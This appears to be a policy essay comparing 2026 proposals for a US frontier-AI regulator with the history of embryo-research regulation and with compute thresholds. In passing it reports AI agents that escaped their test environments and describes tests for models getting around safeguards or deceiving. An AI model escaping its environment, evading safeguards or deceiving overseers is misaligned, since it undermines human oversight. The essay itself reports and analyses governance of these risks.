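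The government had some reason to worry about models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. But it had published no standard for models to meet, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have treated a competitor the same way. When an HFEA committee refuses a research licence, the applicant can at least compare the decision with criteria in an Act.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". It has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director, who answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. According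 to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, they must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. Counting from the announcement, that report is due at the start of February 2027.

The Force cannot order a company to do anything, but some of its leaders run agencies that can. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. A company may find it hard to tell whether it is talking to a coordinator or an investigator. Days before the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk had signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

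### Hassabis's Standards Body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to FINRA and pay for it, and its rules bind them like law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, quotes a supporter of the FINRA model who stresses that the supervising agency can "direct or veto" what such an organisation does.

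The plan would work in stages:

1. The Standards Body would write a set of tests and choose the scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.
2. A company with a frontier model would share it up to 30 days before release. At first this would be voluntary.
3. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for attempts to get around safeguards, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake.
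4. After release, the company would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses.
5. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and staff who could earn high salaries at AI companies. Independent technical experts and people from the open-source community would sit on the board. The staff would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

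A thirty-day review seems workable, since at the pace of releases that the Atlantic Council counted, the body would have two or three models under review at any time. Defining a frontier model by its test scores avoids one weakness of the EU's computing threshold. But the body would have to test a model to find out whether it needed review, so a company that wanted to avoid review might not disclose what its model could do. Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" will discourage this.

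The plan is vague about the fifth stage, which would turn an adviser into a regulator. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, who would decide that the tests had been shown to work, or whether a company whose model failed could appeal. Brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Making the tests compulsory would almost certainly need an Act of Congress. Britain's regulation of fertility clinics similarly moved from a voluntary authority in 1985 to a statutory one in 1991, but the professional bodies that ran the voluntary authority had no power to make Parliament create the statutory one.

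The plan quickly drew support from people who rarely agree. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Their support is good evidence that the plan is politically possible, but weaker evidence that it would restrain anyone, since most of them run AI companies or have opposed stricter rules.

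Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG may be biased because its clients sue brokers, but the difference between its count and FINRA's is large.

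Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Kahn argues that even compulsory tests for the US market would not apply to a foreign government that built a dangerous model for its own army.

### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC. The AI companies would help set its standards, as would Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both had reason to want something more predictable, since OpenAI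 had also changed a model significantly at the government's request before releasing it. When the story ran, it was unclear who would pay for the new body or what tests it would use, and Trump had not yet seen the plan.

According to Kahn, the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that authority covers the securities business, and an executive order alone probably could not extend it to the release of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were also not listed on a stock exchange in July, though both were considering a listing.

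Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create the organisation, but by late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) takes the post as a warning about any agency under the president's control. The accord and the Super Intelligence Force came soon afterwards. Neither includes a test that a model must pass, so the administration seems to have set the FINRA idea aside, at least for now. Hassabis's version appears to have stalled too, because its voluntary stage needs a body to receive the models and nobody has set one up.

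### Presidential removal and Sunstein's commission

Presidents used to be able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss them at will. Presidents had lacked this power for almost a century, according to *AI has no future without credible regulation* (Mukunda, 2026). The case concerned a federal trade commissioner, but the ruling affects any new agency that Congress might create. In 2020, the Court had already refused to let Congress protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. The Federal Reserve remains an exception.

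The decision undercuts a once-popular proposal. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing AI through an "independent oversight body", and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. Wilf-Townsend argues that after *Slaughter*, Congress has to choose between an agency without political independence and a system that relies partly on private regulators.

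Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, wants an agency to regulate AI. In September he published *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), a set of 16 brief notes on the agency's design that he called preliminary. The commission would have five members, so that it would deliberate more than an agency with one head. It could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". Courts would review its rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. The members might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of the commission's creation, in classified and public versions.

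Sunstein says it is "not clear" whether the commission should license models or whether AI companies should pay for it. Without licensing, the commission would resemble the AI Office, which can act against a dangerous model but does not have to approve every new one. The commission could still use emergency orders to stop a release, but only if officials learned of the danger in time.

Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. It might make firing someone politically harder, but a commissioner about to refuse a licence to a company with allies in the White House would be unwise to rely on it. The members of President Bush's bioethics council also served at the president's pleasure, but they could only give advice. An AI regulator's decisions could cost a company billions of dollars,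 so its members would face much greater pressure.

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still pass a law that sets the standard a model must meet, requires the commission to publish its reasons, and lets the company or a member of the public challenge the decision in court. A president can replace a commissioner but not the judge who hears the case. These provisions would now have to provide some of the independence from the president that job protection once gave commissioners, although courts usually defer to an agency's technical judgement and are slow compared with a 30-day review.

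Nobody seems to have introduced a bill for Sunstein's commission.

### A Senate draft

Congress has come closer to a power to refuse in talks between John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report. When the report appeared in September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would test the models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which may lose it votes.

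Thune told Axios that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later Thune said that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight (2026), *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to question officials about the testing centre's capacity and independence.

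A narrower House bill would deal only with emergencies. It would require companies to build in a way to shut a model down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would do much less about one whose files people have already downloaded.

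### Independent standards and auditors

Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, would place independent oversight outside government. He points out that AI companies already have elaborate internal checks. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. However, no independent person verifies that a company followed its own procedures. Gadinis would have a standards board write down what companies must do and auditors check that they did it.

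His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and the profession ran it for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a reform separated the board that writes the standards from the industry that pays for them. Board members gave up their ties to accounting firms, worked full-time and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

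This history supports a less independent system than Gadinis wants. The accountants reformed their standards body because a government agency could refuse to accept its standards. An AI standards board would need a government with similar leverage, and after *Slaughter* the American official with that leverage would work for the president. Gadinis also writes that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system almost intact, which is hard to accept because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the leading AI companies began publishing their frontier safety frameworks.

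Auditors often have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Wilf-Townsend describes a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. There is no comparable evidence about the commercial boards that review medical research in the United States. A legislature could copy the Gujarat arrangement for AI, but only if there were enough qualified auditors.

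Wilf-Townsend supports outside auditors because a president would find them harder to control. Officials cannot summarily dismiss the head of a private auditor, and long contracts could further limit a president's control. He neither expects nor wants complete independence, since voters should have some say over such an important industry. The government would keep national security reviews, and a federal agency would oversee the auditors. Without that oversight, the Supreme Court might object to private bodies exercising public power.

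Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit promotes "independent verification organisations" of this kind, is more confident. He writes that the question of whether the science of AI governance belongs with them is "nearly settled" (Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*). One reader objected that in the June shutdown, the government would not have waited for auditors to agree before it pulled the two models. The objection is right about emergencies, but auditors could still have told the public afterwards whether the danger was real.

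The United States appears to have no national standards board of the kind Gadinis describes, but some states have begun to introduce audits. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for state-approved organisations to assess AI systems. California had just registered auditors when Gadinis wrote in September, and he asked what standard they were supposed to apply.

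The table compares the proposals with the AI Office. Sunstein's notes do not cover appointments to the AI Regulatory Commission, so the entry for them follows from the Constitution. The row on standards and audits assumes that AI would follow the accounting model.

| Body or proposal | Funding | Appointments | Access to models | Power to refuse | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | EU budget | European Commission | Can demand it | Can restrict or withdraw a model | EU courts |
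| Standards Body | Mostly industry | Not specified | Voluntary, later compulsory | Once the tests are compulsory | Not specified |
| White House plan | Undecided | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| AI Regulatory Commission | Perhaps AI companies | President and Senate | Investigations and required reports | Emergency orders, perhaps licences | Federal courts |
| Senate draft | Not known | Not known | Undecided | Can block an unsafe model | Federal courts |
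| Independent standards and audits | Industry, through a foundation | Foundation, with a veto for regulators | Auditors inspect companies | None of its own | Not specified |

### Five unresolved questions

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work but leave five questions open. Nguyen and Tabassi know government testing first-hand, as the NSA's former chief AI officer and the former chief AI adviser at the institute that houses the Commerce Department's testing centre.

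They first ask how an industry-funded body can be independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and the public lost trust in them. FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside, but outsiders can acquire conflicts of interest too. The three authors would therefore divide the work. Industry money would pay only for shared testing equipment, people with no industry funding would define what counts as safe, and research institutions and civil-rights groups would run the evaluations. The authors do not say where the non-industry money would come from. If it came from Congress, the standards would depend on an annual budget.

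National security is harder, because FINRA has never had to deal with such secrets. Test results showing how a model could help someone attack a power grid are dangerous information, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. The public learns nothing if intelligence agencies take over the work, but a body that avoids secret subjects may miss the most serious dangers. The proposal is to decide in advance which findings go to the public, which to the company and which only to people with clearance, since officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

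A third question is who would trust the results. Allied governments may not accept the judgement of an American body funded by American companies. The public may want to know about jobs, privacy and inequality as well as the dangers that worry companies and intelligence agencies. Nguyen et al. would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups. This might increase trust, but it would also bring more disputes into a body that has 30 days to decide.

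Companies currently choose what to show evaluators, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would put access and several years of funding in one contract, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would also include models that companies use only internally, because rules about releases do not cover them. The scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models properly, and most of them work for the companies.

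The question about measurement affects the power to refuse most directly. Models soon reach the top score on a test, testers often fail to report the uncertainty in their results, and a model can change after it passes. The authors would therefore certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring, and state that early evaluations are provisional. Hassabis would eventually make each model pass a test instead. A regulator that certified procedures could refuse a careless company, but would find it harder to justify refusing a dangerous model from a company that had followed them.

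## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Refusing permission is easier when the law has already drawn a clear line, as British law does for embryo research. Harding (2024), in *AI Needs You*, treats the Warnock Committee, which proposed that line, as an example for people who want to govern AI. Harding was the first global head of policy at DeepMind and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. Her argument has three premises:

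1. IVF and AI both raise conflicts between values that technical knowledge cannot settle.
2. A committee that the public trusts can turn such a conflict into workable rules.
3. Clear rules help the research and industry they govern to grow.

If all three are true, a government could appoint a similar committee for AI and expect it to make the industry stronger as well as safer.

### Did clear rules help British research?

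The first premise is right about many uses of AI. A government can't use accuracy tests to decide whether the police should use face recognition, just as the Warnock Committee couldn't use biology to decide how much protection an embryo deserved. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding also objects to the idea that AI is too complex for non-experts. The committee's history supports her, since a philosopher chaired it and its senior biologist taught the other members enough embryology to decide.

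British politicians fought over embryo research for six years after the committee reported, and Parliament settled the main question itself before leaving routine decisions to a regulator. This qualifies the second premise and the BCG Henderson Institute page's claim that Britain succeeded with IVF by depoliticising the technology. A committee on AI could give a government a plan, but the government would still have to defend it.

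The third premise appeals most to governments and has the least evidence. Britain was ahead in IVF before it had any rules, since Louise Brown was born four years before the committee existed. Clear rules can also stop research altogether, as in Germany, which allows no research on human embryos, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension*. Such rules were also not necessary for discovery, since scientists in Wisconsin were the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells.

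The permissiveness of the British rules probably mattered more than their clarity. An article on PoliticsHome calls the 1990 Act "strict yet permissive" and says it supported scientific progress, but warns that it could become a barrier to innovation. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that Danielle Hamm of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks Britain risks "falling behind". The fourteen-day limit is as clear as ever, so clarity alone cannot keep a country in the lead.

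Nobody seems to have measured the Act's effect on research directly. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Studying early human development* draws on a review of British embryo research, but the review covers only work published since 1990, so it has no earlier period to compare against.

Studies of regulation in general do not settle the question either. King's College London's *Regulation and innovation* cites one estimate that the accumulated cost of regulation reduced US growth by 0.8 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2012. It also cites a review that found different effects for different types of regulation, including possible benefits from environmental rules. It argues that for a small company there is "nothing worse than a slow no". Approvals can be slow too, as when the HFEA took nine years to get from a change in the law to the first licence for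 mitochondrial donation.

British embryologists also had more to gain from regulation than AI companies do. In 1985 they faced a ban, and the Act gave them a secure right to continue their work. AI companies can already train and release models without a licence. A clear rule would mainly give them predictability, though the sudden order to suspend two Anthropic models in June 2026 made predictability more valuable.

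### Medicine's shared duties

Harding wants to copy a committee and the law that followed it. Many AI companies and public bodies have instead copied the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many had converged on a set closely resembling the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt expected these principles to achieve less in AI than in medicine because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

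Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, while companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, and its codes grew more detailed as doctors learned from scandals. AI developers come from many fields and may never see the people their work affects.

The third difference is that hospitals, ethics committees and professional boards use tested methods for turning a principle into a decision about a case. AI developers have to work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires, and people who all endorse the word may want incompatible things. The last difference is that a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a computing society can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics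 of the Association for Computing Machinery, one such society, had little effect on the decisions of engineers and students.

Hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt calls this similarity superficial because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. If regulation makes the difference, a legislature could regulate AI as well. Mittelstadt accepts this, and writes that principles could succeed if they led to a legal framework with clear duties to users.

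The history of the National Commission weakens his contrast further. The doctors who withheld penicillin from the men in the Tuskegee study belonged to a profession that had recognized a duty to patients for centuries. Researchers also want knowledge, and that aim can conflict with the interests of the people in their studies. The commission had its greatest influence on research, where medicine's shared aim is least reliable, and it worked through regulations and review boards.

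Mittelstadt's objection is therefore a good reason to expect little from a Belmont Report for AI with no law behind it. It is a weak argument against a licensing body, and he himself recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats his contrast and asks "on whom" anyone could impose rules when software developers have no general licence. Regulators can impose rules for frontier models on the few companies that make them, as the EU already does in its AI Act.

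Sarah Devaney, who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the fourteen-day rule, has a higher opinion of principles. In *Regulate to Innovate* (2026), she thinks the 1990 Act could not have survived so many scientific changes as successfully without ethics at its core. Respect for the autonomy of embryo and egg donors, for example, guided Parliament when it amended the law. She wants shared principles to guide future regulation too, and lists AI among the challenges it will face. But she also credits an experienced regulator and criminal penalties, and Mittelstadt would probably agree that principles can work when backed by both.

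### Who pays for the research

The Common Rule gained much of its force from federal money. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, proposed committees to review AI research, with closer scrutiny for riskier projects. She based them mainly on the biosafety committees that review gene-splicing experiments and added features from the boards that oversee research on people and animals.

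Biosafety committees also depended on grants for their authority, but companies fund their own frontier models. A committee under Jordan's plan could review a university's AI project, but OpenAI or Google would have no grant to lose if they ignored it.

The strongest controls in biomedicine never relied on government grants. Drug trials need a review board's approval whoever pays for them, and Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, licenses private clinics. Governments have similar power over AI companies, which need access to national markets.

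Oversight is harder to start when the work is privately funded. An agency can usually attach conditions to its own grants without waiting for a legislature, but binding a company that spends its own money normally takes a new law, which the company can lobby against. Without such a law, companies can carry on, as private IVF clinics did in the United States.

### Speed

Biomedical rules often took years to follow a report, while frontier models now appear every few months. Anthropic's 2026 releases included Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's figures by 机器之心. That is roughly one release every two months. The table applies this pace to four delays from the history of bioethics.

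| From report to rule | Time taken | New models from one company at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal research (US, 1975) | 79 days | 1 |
| Research on prisoners (US, 1976–78) | 2 years | 12 |
| Warnock Report to Act (UK, 1984–90) | 6 years | 36 |
| Common Rule (US, 1981–91) | 10 years | 60 |

The models also improve faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combined the results of many tests into one index and found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Companies also have better models than the ones they have released. 机器之心 reported that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of this index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

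These figures imply that an advisory commission's report on particular models would be out of date on publication. They matter less for a regulator with general powers. The HFEA, for example, could approve gene editing of embryos in 2016 without a new vote in Parliament. A legislature could likewise define an AI regulator's powers once and let the regulator change its tests as often as necessary.

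The tests would still have to keep up with AI capabilities. Drawing on METR's autumn tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Embryologists did not have this problem, because a later embryo is no harder to date than an earlier one.

### Disputed facts

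People who disagreed about embryo research mostly accepted the same embryology but differed over the moral worth of an early embryo. Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI are often about likelihood rather than values. Hardly anyone wants a model to help terrorists make a biological weapon or to escape its developer's control, but experts differ widely on how likely these things are.

The methods that worked for bioethics commissions suit disagreements about values. Members of the National Commission could accept the same rule for different moral reasons. Members of an AI commission who put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and 30 per cent could also agree on some precautions, but probably not on expensive ones. Averaging their estimates would not make the result correct.

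But facts were disputed in biomedicine too. NIH wrote its first guidelines on gene splicing while scientists were still finding out how dangerous it was, and the HFEA ordered several reviews of mitochondrial donation before it licensed a clinic to offer it. Both bodies treated uncertainty as a reason to proceed in stages, and governments could do the same with AI.

But other biologists could repeat a published experiment, whereas the most important evidence about AI often belongs to one company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusual access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, saying it could help other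 developers.

Even people who saw all this evidence were unsure what it meant. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. A law giving a regulator access to company records would deal with the secrecy, but resolving the uncertainty would require better research.

### Borders

Embryo research and AI companies can both move abroad. National rules on embryos differ widely, and at least one New York doctor has crossed a border to avoid restrictions. King's College London names the United States, Singapore and Estonia as places where innovative companies might go for faster decisions.

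The British limit was still useful despite these differences. More than a dozen countries adopted the same limit without a treaty, and scientists had reasons to stay, including public funding, colleagues and a legal right to do their work. AI companies also have reasons to accept rules in places where they want customers. A company that moved its headquarters would still be subject to the AI Act if it sold its models in the EU.

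The comparison fails on the risk to people in other countries. If a laboratory abroad grows an embryo for 20 days, some people in Britain may object, but it does not put them in danger. Someone could use a model developed abroad to help attack British hospitals, and once a developer publishes the model's files, anyone can copy them. Britain could settle its own policy on embryos even if no other country agreed, but no country can protect itself from dangerous AI by regulating only its own companies.

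Harding's book has another example that fits this problem better, the 1967 treaty in which rival powers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space. Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review*, which reviews the book, doubts that even this treaty is a good guide, because companies rather than states are driving AI. That is a fair point about who makes the technology, but governments could still agree on what to require of the companies in their territory.

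### Fourteen days and 10²⁶ operations

Lawmakers have already tried to give AI a fixed line like the fourteen-day limit, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

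That would put it above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The 14-day limit on embryo research and limits on AI training compute both use a number that can be recorded and that stands in for something harder to measure. Warnock pointed out that "everyone can keep and examine records" of an embryo's age (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026), and developers can also keep records of the computing they use. Day fourteen comes just before the primitive streak appears, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that the amount of computing indicates a model's capabilities and risks.

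Human embryos, however, still form the primitive streak at about the same age as they did in 1984. Better laboratory methods have let scientists keep embryos alive for longer, but an embryo is still at the same stage on day fourteen. With AI, better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold corresponds to more capability over time.

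On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, he also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

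The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the threshold. A law that relied on 10²⁶ alone would still miss some of the most capable models in the world. The original post also concluded that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres would be harder to enforce if developers could manage with smaller ones.

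Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The same threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of these would be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary models while also being too lax for the most efficient developers.

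The computing a model uses while it runs also matters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens for the attempt. Such a change makes a large difference to what a model can do without changing the total computing used to train it.

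| | Fourteen-day limit | Training-compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What people count | Days of development | Operations used in training |
| What the number stands for | The embryo's stage | The model's likely capability |
| Effect of better technology | Scientists can reach the limit | The same number allows more capability |
| Result of crossing it | A crime | Additional legal duties |

Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ FLOPs as the threshold for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this would probably affect the company more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own models, though a lower threshold would still need regular revision.

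Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. A lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below certain scores until they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses.

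Kaplan objects that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. 机器之心 reports figures that support him. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for a good loss score. An embryologist has no comparable way to make a twenty-day embryo count as a younger one.

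The fourteen-day limit is also under pressure, but for a different reason. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research in 2021, and the Dutch Health Council recommended extending the limit to 28 days in 2023. According to BioNews' *28 day rule for embryo research in the Netherlands*, the council considered how much protection an embryo deserves, the possible benefits of research and society's views. Its members could disagree about where to set the limit without doubting that counting days measures an embryo's age.

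A legal threshold does not always have to be as reliable as the embryo limit, which must be exact because breaking it is a crime. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations takes on expensive duties but can continue its work. Lawmakers can defend a low threshold as a way to decide which models a regulator should examine, but no number of operations would stay accurate for long as the only test of which models are dangerous.
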